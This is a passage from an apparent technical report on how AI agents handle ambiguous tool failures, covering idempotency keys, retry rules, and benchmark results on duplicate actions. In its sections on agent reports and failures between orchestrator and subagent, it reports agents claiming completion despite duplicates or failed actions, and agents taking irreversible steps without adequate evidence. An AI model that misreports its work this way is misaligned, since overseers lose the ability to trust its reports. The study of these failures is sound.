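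Letting the agent decide how to spend its budget of checks seems risky. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites a measurement by Nakayashiki in which agents concentrated their checks on memories that supported their existing plan, and far less often checked memories that stated a constraint that mattered to the decision. In *Safe Under Budget?*, a study of a small model, agents with too few checks sometimes completed actions without the evidence they needed, most clearly when they could inspect only some of the evidence. A harness could prevent this by blocking an unprotected retry until the required check has run, and halting if the budget runs out first.

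### Expected cost against the worst case

The cost threshold selects the action with the lowest expected cost. A stricter, worst-case rule forbids any action that could add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in any state consistent with the evidence, however unlikely. Liu and colleagues' retry rule works this way. After the empty list, the cost threshold allows a retry with a 14% chance of a $40 duplicate, but the worst-case rule forbids it.

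The expected-cost rule accepts repeated harm as long as the average cost is low enough. If 1,000 payments like this one time out, about 700 lists will be empty. The orchestrator pays all 700 again and creates about 100 duplicates. At $40 each, the duplicates cost $4,000, while holding would have cost $12,000. But the business saves the money while the suppliers deal with the unexpected payments and refunds, so the $40 should include their trouble too.

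An error in the estimates also affects every decision that uses them. Suppose a backlog at the bank means that half of the 700 missing payments are still in flight. Paying all 700 again would create 350 duplicates and cost $14,000, twice as much as holding. Even when the probability of harm is low, the orchestrator doesn't have permission to retry a payment whose approval has expired.

The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness. With a one-in-a-million chance of a $200 duplicate, the expected cost of a retry is a fiftieth of a cent. Refusing 1,000 such retries would cost about $20,000 in omissions to avoid an expected 20 cents in duplicates. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* examined simulated airline jobs where a lookup the agent needed had failed. Agents that stopped, handed the job over or required a fresh check made fewer changes without evidence, but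 they worked less independently or relied more on people and fallback procedures.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version that the agent should carry out and another that it should decline. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models available by May 2026 scored 59.5%. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that they couldn't make the new booking. Newer models may do better, but these results are a reason to put the decision rule in the harness instead of relying on the model's judgement.

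The worst-case rule also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide which states are compatible with the evidence. Leaving a state off the list treats its probability as zero. If the list includes the possibility that the bank will execute the request a year from now, the rule blocks every unprotected retry for a year. But the rule allows a retry that may create a duplicate payment if the list leaves out late execution.

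Wang and colleagues use a rule that falls between the two. Their agent may act only if the expected loss is below a set limit, the expected loss is no higher than the cost of declining, and the probability of a loss above the limit is small enough. Suppose the operator sets the limit at $100 and accepts at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. The $40 duplicate can't exceed the limit, so the rule allows the retry. With a $200 duplicate and a 5% initial chance of a request in flight, the expected-cost rule approved the retry. Wang and colleagues' rule blocks it because, after the empty list, there is a 7.7% chance of losing $200.

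### A controller that uses both

Zhu and colleagues combine the two approaches differently. Their recovery controller first removes every action that fails a worst-case check, then uses probabilities to choose among the rest.

The controller keeps a set of all the states that the world could be in, given the evidence so far. A state includes the effects that have happened, the requests still in flight, what queries can show, and the keys the service remembers. After each action, the controller works out what response each state would have produced and discards the states that don't match the actual response:

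*B*ₜ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*ₜ) : *s* ∈ *B*ₜ and obs(*s*, *a*ₜ) = *o*ₜ₊₁ }

Here *B*ₜ is the set of states at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the response. The function *f* gives the state that follows from an action, and obs gives the response a state would produce.

For the invoice, the set starts with three possible states: the payment never executed, it executed at once, or it will execute 90 seconds after the request. Suppose the list of payments runs 30 seconds behind. At second 70, the list covers only the first 40 seconds, so an empty list rules out "executed at once" but not the late payment. At second 125, the list covers everything up to second 95. If the payment appears, the job is done. If it doesn't, only "never executed" remains and the controller can safely pay. If a response fits none of the states, the controller reports a contradiction and stops.

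To make these predictions, the controller needs a description of what the service can do:

- **Repeats:** whether the service recognises a repeated key, and for how long.
- **Queries:** whether a query returns the current state or the history of requests, how reliable it is, and how far it runs behind.
- **In-flight limit:** how long an accepted request can take to have an effect.
- **Replies:** whether a reply confirms that the work is finished or only that the request arrived.
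- **Compensation:** which effects the service can reverse, and under what conditions.
- **Permission:** how long an approval lasts, and whether the service checks it when accepting the request or when carrying it out.
- **Resources:** the fees, the number of calls allowed and the deadline.

The timing of the service's permission check can matter as much as the key. If approval for the invoice expires at 5 p.m. and the bank checks approval only when it accepts a request, a request accepted at 4:59 can still move money after 5. If the bank offers no way to cancel, the controller can't guarantee that no money will move after the approval expires.

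The controller can query, write, wait, compensate or hand the task to a person. For each action, it simulates every remaining state, lets all requests with known delays finish, and compares the result with that of taking no new action. It rejects the action if, in any state, it would add a duplicate, an unauthorised effect, an invalid compensation or a step whose prerequisites aren't in place. At second 70, paying the invoice again without a key fails this check, while waiting passes.

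If a request is in flight with no known time limit, the controller keeps it marked as unknown and won't certify that the job is complete. It can certify completion only if every state that is still possible meets the goal now and will continue to meet it as pending requests take effect.

A planner looks up to six decisions ahead and chooses, from the actions that pass, the one with the highest probability of certified completion. It breaks ties by how much of the job would get done, and then by cost.

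### How well the controller worked

Zhu and colleagues first tested the planner on 37 cases from 20 invented business scenarios. It certified 28 as safely completed, and three simpler methods with the same information and worst-case check also certified 28 each. One followed fixed rules based on the service's capabilities, another prioritized queries before continuing, and the third looked only one step ahead. A method that stopped immediately certified two.

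None of the methods added a violation, but they all used the same check to block violations. None of them completed nine of the cases, which had obstacles such as a missing query, an effect that could land after the deadline, or a risk of duplication that existed before recovery began. Planning cost 188 units in simulated fees, compared with 192 for the capability rules, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time instead of 0.14. An earlier version certified only 27 cases, because in one case it kept waiting instead of starting a compensation. For an operator who knows the tool contract, simple rules with a strict check look like a better place to start than a planner.

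The second test measured whether the planner's advice helped language models. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each attempted 29 cases with and without a recommended next action. In both conditions, the model chose what to propose, and the worst-case check blocked unsafe proposals. The models safely completed 30 of 58 episodes with advice, compared with 9 of 58 without it. All 9 episodes completed safely without advice were also completed safely with it.

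The check rejected 317 of 399 proposals as unsafe without advice and 123 of 272 with it. False claims that the job was complete fell from 218 to 76. The models still made many bad proposals with advice, so the check remained necessary. The improvement came from only eight of the 19 task families, and the two conditions tied in the other 11.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the simpler rules. Since those rules had matched the planner in the first test, their advice might have helped the models just as much. Both models are far weaker than the best ones now available, which may need the advice less. The test used new cases, but they came from task families that Zhu and colleagues had used while developing the system.

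The most important limitation is that the controller receives the transition model in advance. The model lists every possible starting state, every possible delay, and the full sequence of outcomes for later attempts in each case, so the controller only lacks information about which case is real. A timeout from a real bank doesn't come with this list. If the true state is missing from it, an unexpected response may reveal the error, but the error may also go undetected and lead the controller to approve a harmful action. Zhu and colleagues also chose the probabilities themselves instead of estimating them from real incidents.

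### A decision table

The table applies when a request has timed out and the job still needs doing. If a check finds that the action was completed, the orchestrator doesn't need to repeat it. Where the table calls for the cost threshold, *p* has to reflect how reliable the read-back is. For example, if the list of payments misses 20% of completed payments, an empty list raises *p* to 0.79 rather than 0.857. That still meets the threshold when a duplicate costs $40.

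| Original key | Read-back | In-flight limit | Duplicate is cheap to reverse | Duplicate is irreversible or costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced and still valid | Any | Any | Resend with the same key | Resend with the same key |
| None | Accurate, with a known delay | Known | Wait for the limit plus the delay, check, and retry if the action is missing. Retry sooner if waiting costs more than the risk. | Wait for the limit plus the delay, check, and retry if the action is missing |
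| None | Accurate, with a known delay | Unknown | Check, retry if *p* passes the cost threshold, and reverse any duplicate that appears later | Check, then halt and hand over if the action is missing |
| None | May miss completed actions | Known or unknown | Check, lower *p* to allow for missed actions, and retry only if it still passes | Halt and ask someone who can see the service's own records |
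| None | None | Known or unknown | Halt and ask someone who can see the service's own records | Halt and ask someone who can see the service's own records |

The answer in the bottom row is the same in both columns because an orchestrator can't reverse a duplicate it can't find. The $40 figure in the invoice example applies only if somebody notices the second payment. When the in-flight limit is unknown, that payment may appear hours after the retry, so the orchestrator has to keep the record open and check again later.

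## What experiments show about agents after an ambiguous action

Unless the harness has a built-in decision table, the agent decides for itself what to do after a timeout. Several experiments from 2026 tested agents in this situation. They used simulated services that log every effect, so the experimenters could see whether a payment happened once, twice or not at all.

### How Limbo works

Li's experiment consists of 25,930 test runs. Limbo simulates six services, which handle social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, database records and software deployments. Only the billing service and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys. Some read-backs are always up to date, others lag by two or three minutes, and one social platform has no way to list posts.

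In each run, an agent gets an ordinary office job, such as charging three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. The longest job needs about ten writes. The test software picks one write in advance and attaches one of twelve faults to it. Seven faults give the agent an ambiguous timeout or server error. One delivers the request twice while reporting success (redelivery), and four are clear refusals, such as a message to slow down. Every model gets the same fault at the same write.

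The agent can read back, wait on a simulated clock, or ask a simulated human operator, who looks up what really happened and replies after 15 simulated minutes. When the agent finishes, it files a report and can list any operations it is unsure about.

A program then compares the log of effects with what the job required. A run is an exactly-once success if every required effect is in place at the end, the agent damaged no unrelated records, and no effect ever happened too many times. Li tested nine models in a simple loop and ran some models in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

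### Where a careful check works

The table shows how often each model duplicated a write in the simple loop. The first column of figures combines three faults that an immediate read-back can resolve: a lost reply, a server error after the work was done, and a half-finished batch.

| Model | Faults a read-back resolves | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
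| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li counts the first six as frontier models. When the service had acted and only the reply was lost, they created a duplicate in just 0.5% of runs, because they almost always read back before acting. GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash created one in 18%. When the server returned a misleading error, the rates rose to 8% for the frontier models and 47% for the other two. Agents completed the job in 99% of runs when the write had never executed, so the frontier models were not avoiding duplicates by doing nothing.

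*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on AppWorld tasks. In one condition, a write returns a server error that doesn't show whether it took effect. By then, the service has either finished the write or cancelled it. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.2% of tasks with this fault and 96.6% without it, and GPT-6 Astra's completion rate did not fall. But the average across all 16 models fell from 69.5% to 56.6%. Agents mishandled the fault in about half of the runs that had it. This count includes runs where the agent repeated a write without checking and the app refused the repeat. Of the mishandled runs, 41% ended in a duplicate effect.

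### Where the same check fails

Reading back before retrying worked well for lost replies but often failed when the write committed late. The six frontier models duplicated the write in 56% of the late-commit runs because they read back while the request was still in flight, found nothing, and sent it again.

Agents that waited before trying again did no better. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a delayed read-back, and they waited the length of its documented lag after the error. Suppose an email goes out at second 90 and appears in the Sent folder 120 seconds later, at second 210. An agent that gets a timeout at second 30 and waits 120 seconds will check at second 150 and find nothing.

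GPT-6 Astra did best, although its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 42%. In one run Li describes, a LinkedIn post timed out and the agent asked the operator instead of posting again. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same fault, checked the list of posts, published again and created a duplicate. Among the 84 late-commit runs where the agent never repeated the write, 99% were exactly-once successes.

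Redelivery produced a duplicate in 74% of runs with frontier models, and the rate barely differed between models. Nothing prompts the agent to check for a duplicate, so only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent one. In the other runs, the write presumably carried a key or was harmless to repeat.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the service

Li fitted a statistical model that predicts duplicates from the AI model, the tool contract and the type of fault. Li then used Shapley decomposition to divide the statistical model's explanatory power among these three factors, by averaging how much each one improves the prediction across every order in which the factors can be added.

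| Factor | Faults a read-back resolves | Faults it cannot resolve |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

These are shares of the variation that the three factors explain together, so they don't mean that the contract caused 81% of the duplicates. They also depend on which models and services were tested. In the harness experiment, which used only frontier models, the AI model's share for resolvable faults was 39%, because those models behaved similarly.

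Li decided to split the faults into two groups after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis, which pooled them, attributed 36% to the contract and only 9% to the AI model. The split is more informative because the two groups need different remedies, and it agrees with the proof that checking alone can't handle a late commit. A better model would help the invoice job if the bank's reply got lost. If the payment were still being processed, switching models would help much less than switching to a bank that accepts keys.

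The choice of harness made almost no difference to the duplicate rate, which was 27% in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes, 30% in Codex CLI and 26% in the simple loop. Token use differed far more, with about 153,000 tokens (units of text) for a Codex CLI run and about 12,000 for a run in the simple loop.

### Putting keys on every write

To measure the effect of the contract directly, Li reran four models with one change. Every write that could create a duplicate now accepted an idempotency key, and the tool descriptions explained how to use it. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redelivery.

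The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. In late-commit runs, agents repeated writes with their original keys 432 times and caused no duplicates. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate.

A key does nothing if the service ignores it, as Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) show in *UndoBench*. Their benchmark runs each workflow twice from the same starting conditions, once with a fault and once without, so that a failure to recover isn't confused with an inability to do the job. The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows, always using a lost reply as the fault. The models completed 84% of the fault-free runs. When they could do the job without a fault, they recovered from the lost reply only 47% of the time.

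With automatic retries and no keys, 53% of trials had a duplicate. Putting a key on every write reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services enforced keys. Those three had no duplicates. Sah and colleagues then tested the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with all 12 services enforcing keys. Duplicates disappeared, and the recovery rate rose from 33% to 97%. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model returned an empty or invalid response before making any tool call.

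Duplicates fell to zero in UndoBench but only to 4% in Limbo, perhaps because UndoBench's software attached the keys, while the agents in Limbo had to attach them themselves. UndoBench's software computes each key from the task and the details of the call, so in real work it could also block an intentional repeat.

Two other projects reach compatible conclusions. Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) gives agents identical timeouts in paired situations, one where the action took effect and one where it didn't. Li reports that without a status query or a stable key, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time. IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy (2026), tests several ways of retrying with scripted agents instead of language models, and found that keys prevent duplicates only if they stay the same across attempts. Scripted agents can't show how often a real model would change a key,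 but Limbo suggests that this is rare, since it found two cases among the late-commit retries.

### Waiting for late requests

If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness can delay a retry until the first request should have finished. Li tested this with software that blocks a repeated write, waits a set time plus the documented lag of the read-back, and then checks whether the first write took effect. In one set of runs, every late request took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, the delays were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few were very long. They ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with half at five minutes or less and 18% over an hour.

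| Policy | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Average run | Exactly-once success, heavy-tailed delays | Average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 min |
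| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |

When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes worked better than offering keys, because the agents didn't always use the keys correctly. Waiting also added less than a minute to the average run. This favors waiting when a service guarantees a short limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

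With heavy-tailed delays, moving from one minute to five raised success by 25 percentage points. Moving from five minutes to an hour added only 17 more and made the average run eight times as long. Keys were faster and more reliable. The figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, and real services may have shorter or longer tails.

Li also tested a reference policy that could see requests in flight and blocked any retry that would become a duplicate. Even this policy reached only 87% exactly-once success across the full mix of faults with the original services. Almost all of its duplicates came from redelivery to services without keys.

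### Retries that the model never sees

Many software libraries retry a failed request automatically. Li imitated this by having the harness resend a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because when a reply was lost, the harness repeated the action before the model received any sign of a problem.

This erased most of the stronger models' advantage. GPT-6 Sol dropped from 79% to 51%, while MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models in this test, dropped from 59% to 48%. GPT-6 Sol would normally have checked first, but here it had no opportunity to do so.

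UndoBench's automatic retries had a similar effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 66% of the lost-reply trials. In Limbo, where the model chose whether to retry, it produced duplicates in 14% of runs with faults that a read-back could resolve. The services and faults differ too much to attribute the whole gap to automatic retries, but both results suggest that developers should turn them off for any write without an enforced key.

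### Software that checks before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before allowing a retry. They tested it with Gemini Flash-Lite on two jobs. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. They compared the wrapped agent with a baseline at three fault levels, with 25 runs in each combination. At the highest level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent.

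| Share of runs with a duplicate | Low faults | Medium faults | High faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer activation, baseline | 20% | 44% | 72% |
| Customer activation, wrapper | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| Invoice, baseline | 32% | 52% | 76% |
| Invoice, wrapper | 0% | 16% | 20% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the baseline was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Many current models check without being told to. When Li reproduced the wrapper's check-first rule in Limbo, Claude Opus 5.5 had 77% exactly-once success both with and without the rule, while MAI-Code 1.1 Flash improved from 59% to 62%.

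The wrapped agent also scored 100% on customer activation at the highest fault level while creating duplicates in 20% of runs, which task success does not measure.

Mansoor and colleagues then tested checking and retrying separately. The baseline created duplicates in about 42% of runs. An agent that checked but never retried did so in 20%, and the full wrapper, which checked and then retried if the action seemed to be missing, did so in 28%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from checking. The agent that never retried also completed slightly more tasks than the full wrapper, 80% compared with 72%. With so few runs, the differences between these two may be due to chance, although a retry does create another opportunity for a duplicate.

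### When a check does harm

*Agents in Limbo* reports that agents duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check whether a write had taken effect. On the platform with no list of posts, frontier models created duplicates in 13% of runs where the write had taken effect or was about to. When they could check a write that had no key, the rate was 28% with an up-to-date read-back and 31% with a delayed one.

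This was because agents without a read-back asked the operator in 87% of these runs, and the operator knew the answer. Agents with a read-back used it and relied on the result. Li concludes that a read-back that can't show late or pending effects is worse than none. This conclusion rests on a single platform and holds only if asking a person works well, which it did almost perfectly in Limbo. With no operator to ask, an agent that can't check would have to guess or give up.

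A delayed read-back can cause duplicates even when nothing is in flight. Among runs where the reply was lost and the agent checked before acting again, the duplicate rate was 0.8% with an up-to-date read-back and 13.4% with a delayed one.

Li also built a more ambitious protection layer, the guard. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, reads back after the documented lag, and blocks repeats it can't check. It also adds a note to the model's context when an outcome is unknown. The guard raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's exactly-once success rate from 59% to 76% but did little for stronger models, and GPT-6 Sol got slightly worse.

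The problem seems to have been the note, which told the model that the guard would verify before any identical retry. In late-commit runs, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator 3% of the time, down from 12%, and checked and retried 88% of the time, up from 59%. But the guard's check couldn't detect requests in flight either, so duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without offering to resolve it.

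### Faults that strike halfway

Most of these experiments test a single write that either happened or didn't. Sah and colleagues also interrupted writes partway through, in four multi-step workflows. The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered, counting only the trials where they could do the job when there was no fault.

| Recovery method | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change, before the reply |
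|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where the service enforces them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| The agent's own log of calls | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Before any change, every method worked equally well because repeating the call was harmless. After the change, checking helped most. Relying on the agent's own log was little better than retrying blindly, because the log showed that the agent had sent the request but not whether the service had acted on it.

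Almost nothing worked when the action was interrupted partway through. Checking helped only in a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new version already existed and go on to direct users to it. In a file upload, the check didn't show the parts that had already arrived, so the agent sent them again. In the workflow for Git, a tool that tracks changes to files, the interrupted operation left a lock file that made later attempts fail, and the recovery software had no step for removing it. An agent therefore needs a permitted way to repair a problem as well as a way to detect it.

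In Limbo, by contrast, putting keys on every write cut duplicates in half-finished batches from 25% to 0%. Its service resumes an interrupted batch when it receives the same key again. A service that uses keys only to identify repeated calls can't do this, so anyone relying on keys for a multi-step operation needs to know how the service handles a half-finished one.

### How wording changes the decision

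Every job in Limbo ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed this sentence for six models and reran the same situations. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. The duplicate rate hardly changed for redelivery, because the agent never sees that fault and so can't respond to it.

Most of the first increase came from weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the rate for frontier models rose from 4% to 7%. Few people who ask an assistant to pay an invoice would think to add "exactly once", so Limbo's main results may be too optimistic for everyday use. Accurate documentation also matters, since duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on a matched set of runs when Li removed the statements about delays from the tool descriptions.

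Liu and colleagues found that even the name of an irrelevant item can change the decision. RetryBench has 1,728 single decisions about four software tasks, such as publishing a release. In its first study, the prompt states that the original call timed out, that a search found nothing, and that the search may be out of date. It also includes the key from the original request and states that the service will remove any repeat with that key. The correct decision is to retry with that key. Most versions of the prompt also mention a second key, which gives no protection against duplicates.

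| Description of the second key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

These results are for GPT-5.6 Luna. The word "recovery" may have suggested that the second key was meant for this situation. Three similar phrases had much the same effect. Luna used the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with those phrases, compared with 113 of 120 with three neutral phrases. The "unrelated" label caused no duplicates but made Luna leave nearly half of the cases unresolved. It would have scored as well as the neutral label on a test that counted only duplicates.

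GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose the valid key every time, so this is a weakness of one model in one configuration. Liu and colleagues added the second key as a stress test and don't know how often one would appear in practice, though a subagent could plausibly find one in a log that covers several payments. If the harness attached the valid key itself, the subagent wouldn't have to choose.

In a second study, without keys, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of options. A developer could therefore change how often an agent retries by reordering the list. The prompts didn't explain how reliable the search was, so the result doesn't show which order produces better decisions.

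### Agents that do nothing

Weaker agents don't always retry too much. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 12 jobs that involved changing something, such as making a booking. The first attempt at the main operation returned an unclear status, but the operation had worked in half of the runs.

In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agent neither checked the affected item nor successfully repeated the operation. Most of these agents submitted their work anyway. When the operation had worked, agents completed the job in 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 without any fault. When it hadn't, they completed only 14 of 180.

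An agent that ignores the problem therefore looks competent whenever the action happened to succeed. Qwen3.6 27B, one of the two best models, completed 11 of the 12 jobs that had no fault but only 11 of the 24 that had one.

Results also depend heavily on the test. Limbo's agents completed the job in 99% of the runs where the write had never executed, but most of them used much larger models, and their instructions stressed that each action should happen exactly once. A harness for small models may need to force a check after an unclear reply and block unsafe retries.

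An agent's behavior in a single decision can also be a misleading guide to its behavior over a longer job. In a supporting test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In Limbo's late-commit runs, the same model created duplicates 65% of the time. The tasks and settings were different, but an agent that holds back once may still repeat the write a few steps later.

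### What agents report afterwards

The agents' own reports rarely revealed the duplicates. Limbo's agents reported completion in 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate. In 80% of the 1,279, they reported completion and listed no operation as uncertain.

An agent that fails to report a duplicate action isn't always careless. After a redelivery, it has seen only a success message and has no reason to report a problem. After a late commit, it has usually checked, found nothing and acted on that evidence. But the agent knew about the timeout, and a useful report would have mentioned it, because someone reading "invoice paid" has no reason to look for a second payment.

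Li also found no sign that agents take more care when an action is harder to undo. After an ambiguous fault, agents repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference is too uncertain to show that agents are less careful with irreversible actions.

### How far the results carry over

All of these experiments used simulated services, and the experimenters chose how often each fault occurred, so the overall duplicate rates are a poor guide to ordinary business. Suppose that every ambiguous timeout is either a lost reply or a late commit, and that agents create duplicates at Limbo's frontier rates of 0.5% after a lost reply and 56% after a late commit. If 5% of the timeouts are late commits, agents would create about 3 duplicates per 100 timeouts. If half are late commits, they would create about 28. None of the studies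 includes a bank's actual mix of faults.

The experiments also use few distinct tasks. Limbo has 12 job templates, UndoBench's main study has 12 workflows, RetryBench has four tasks, and Mansoor and colleagues have two. Thousands of runs on the same few tasks give precise results for those tasks but don't show how well the results apply to others. In UndoBench, keys raised the overall recovery rate by 11 percentage points, but the gain came from only a few of the 12 workflows, so the uncertainty was too large to rule out no improvement.

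The tasks are also short, and each run normally contains one planned fault. A long job could have several, and the second might occur while the agent is still dealing with the first. UndoBench's design includes faults during compensation, but Sah and colleagues haven't tested them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what an agent does when, for example, the refund for a double payment also times out.

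Limbo's operator is better informed than most real ones would be, and always answered truthfully within 15 minutes except in one test, where nobody replied. The agents' duplicate rate was 26% in that test and 28% when the operator answered, so losing the operator didn't make them retry more overall. An operator who answers wrongly could do more damage than one who doesn't reply, for example by looking at the same delayed list as the agent and confirming that no payment exists.

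Finally, these experiments test one agent at a time. The agent that sends the payment also receives the timeout, has the key it used and can query the bank itself. An orchestrator that delegated the payment may have only its subagent's report.

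## What experiments show about failures between orchestrator and subagent

Stojanovska and colleagues measured how delegation affects accuracy by giving the same questions to a model working alone and to the same model acting as an orchestrator. The questions were about facts such as a book's publication year or a country's growth rate. The orchestrator had to pass every question to a subagent in one setup, and could also answer from memory in another. The orchestrator had no web search of its own and received only each subagent's final answer.

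The table gives average accuracy across four models and four sets of questions.

| Setup | Facts from before the models' training cutoff | Facts from after it |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |

Delegation did little harm to accuracy on older facts but lowered it by about ten percentage points on newer ones, though the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 got 89% of recent growth rates right on its own but only 35% when forced to delegate. In six of eight comparisons, however, a small Qwen model did better when forced to delegate.

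### How information gets lost

Some errors began with the orchestrator's instruction. GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. It asked its subagent about a song with the same title, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. Checking the answer against the instruction wouldn't have exposed this mistake.

Other errors happened because the subagent left out information. In the World Bank case, the subagent did not report that the site had refused access, so the orchestrator kept repeating a request that was bound to fail.

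Stojanovska and colleagues tested whether telling subagents to report any page they can't open improves accuracy on prompts about recent growth rates. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 44% with forced delegation and from 43% to 51% with optional delegation, still far below the 89% it achieved alone. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73% to 64% and from 70% to 62%, respectively. Chance may explain part of these changes, since each condition had only 30 prompts. The instruction may also have helped little because knowing that a page can't be opened doesn't give the orchestrator another source.

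Orchestrators also repeated work that had succeeded. They delegated the same task again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of correct answers about newer ones. If an orchestrator did this after 8.8% of completed payments and the bank couldn't recognise repeats, it would pay 88 of every 1,000 invoices twice. The rate for payments could be quite different.

### How researchers count silent failures

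Ma and colleagues found that about 75% of failures were silent, but that figure depends on how they distinguished silent failures from other failures. Their failure analysis focuses on three multi-agent designs answering questions with known answers. GPT-4o-mini sorted the failures into categories.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified content | 47.61% | Silent |
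| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Software exception | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

The two silent categories add up to 75.27%, slightly more than the published total of 75.17%. A bigger problem is that the total excludes empty answers, which an orchestrator may receive without any error message. Counting them as silent would raise the share to 91%. The categories are also hard to apply. When one system apologised and said its tools couldn't answer the question, one model classed the response as an empty answer and another classed it as a wrong fact.

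Even when a run times out, the work may have been done. In one of the three designs, an agent repeatedly found the correct answer, but the agent that revised the plan kept rejecting it until the run timed out.

Advani counted false claims of success in customer-service jobs by searching each failed run's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed". Human reviewers agreed with the resulting labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In its written reasoning, Qwen often argued that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The agents in this study worked alone, so the rates don't measure delegation. But an orchestrator that sees only a subagent's final message would have to rely on the same kind of text.

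Ordinary software can also fail silently. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents and tools. In 3 of 19 scenarios, the workflow hit a combination of failures its designers hadn't planned for, skipped the affected step and finished normally. The paper promotes a competing design, so the rate may not be typical of LangGraph workflows.

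### Gray failure

Before AI agents existed, engineers called this kind of problem a gray failure, in which a component is partly broken but looks healthy to some observers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers pings and reports that it is healthy while a faulty processor core makes its applications extremely slow. *When Errors Become Narratives* traces the idea to Huang and colleagues, who called the disagreement between observers "differential observability".

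*MeshHeal* (2026) applies the term to agents that still communicate and return valid responses but have become worse at some tasks. Other agents can only infer this decline from the quality of the work.

The same mismatch occurs when a subagent reports paying an invoice but hasn't paid it. The harness shows a running process and the orchestrator has received a report of success, but the bank has no record of a payment.

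*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) argues that agents make gray failure worse. In older systems, the observer typically had no signal of the problem. An agent can give a convincing false report, such as a detailed account of a payment that never happened. A missing report would at least give the orchestrator a reason to investigate.

### Typed failure reports

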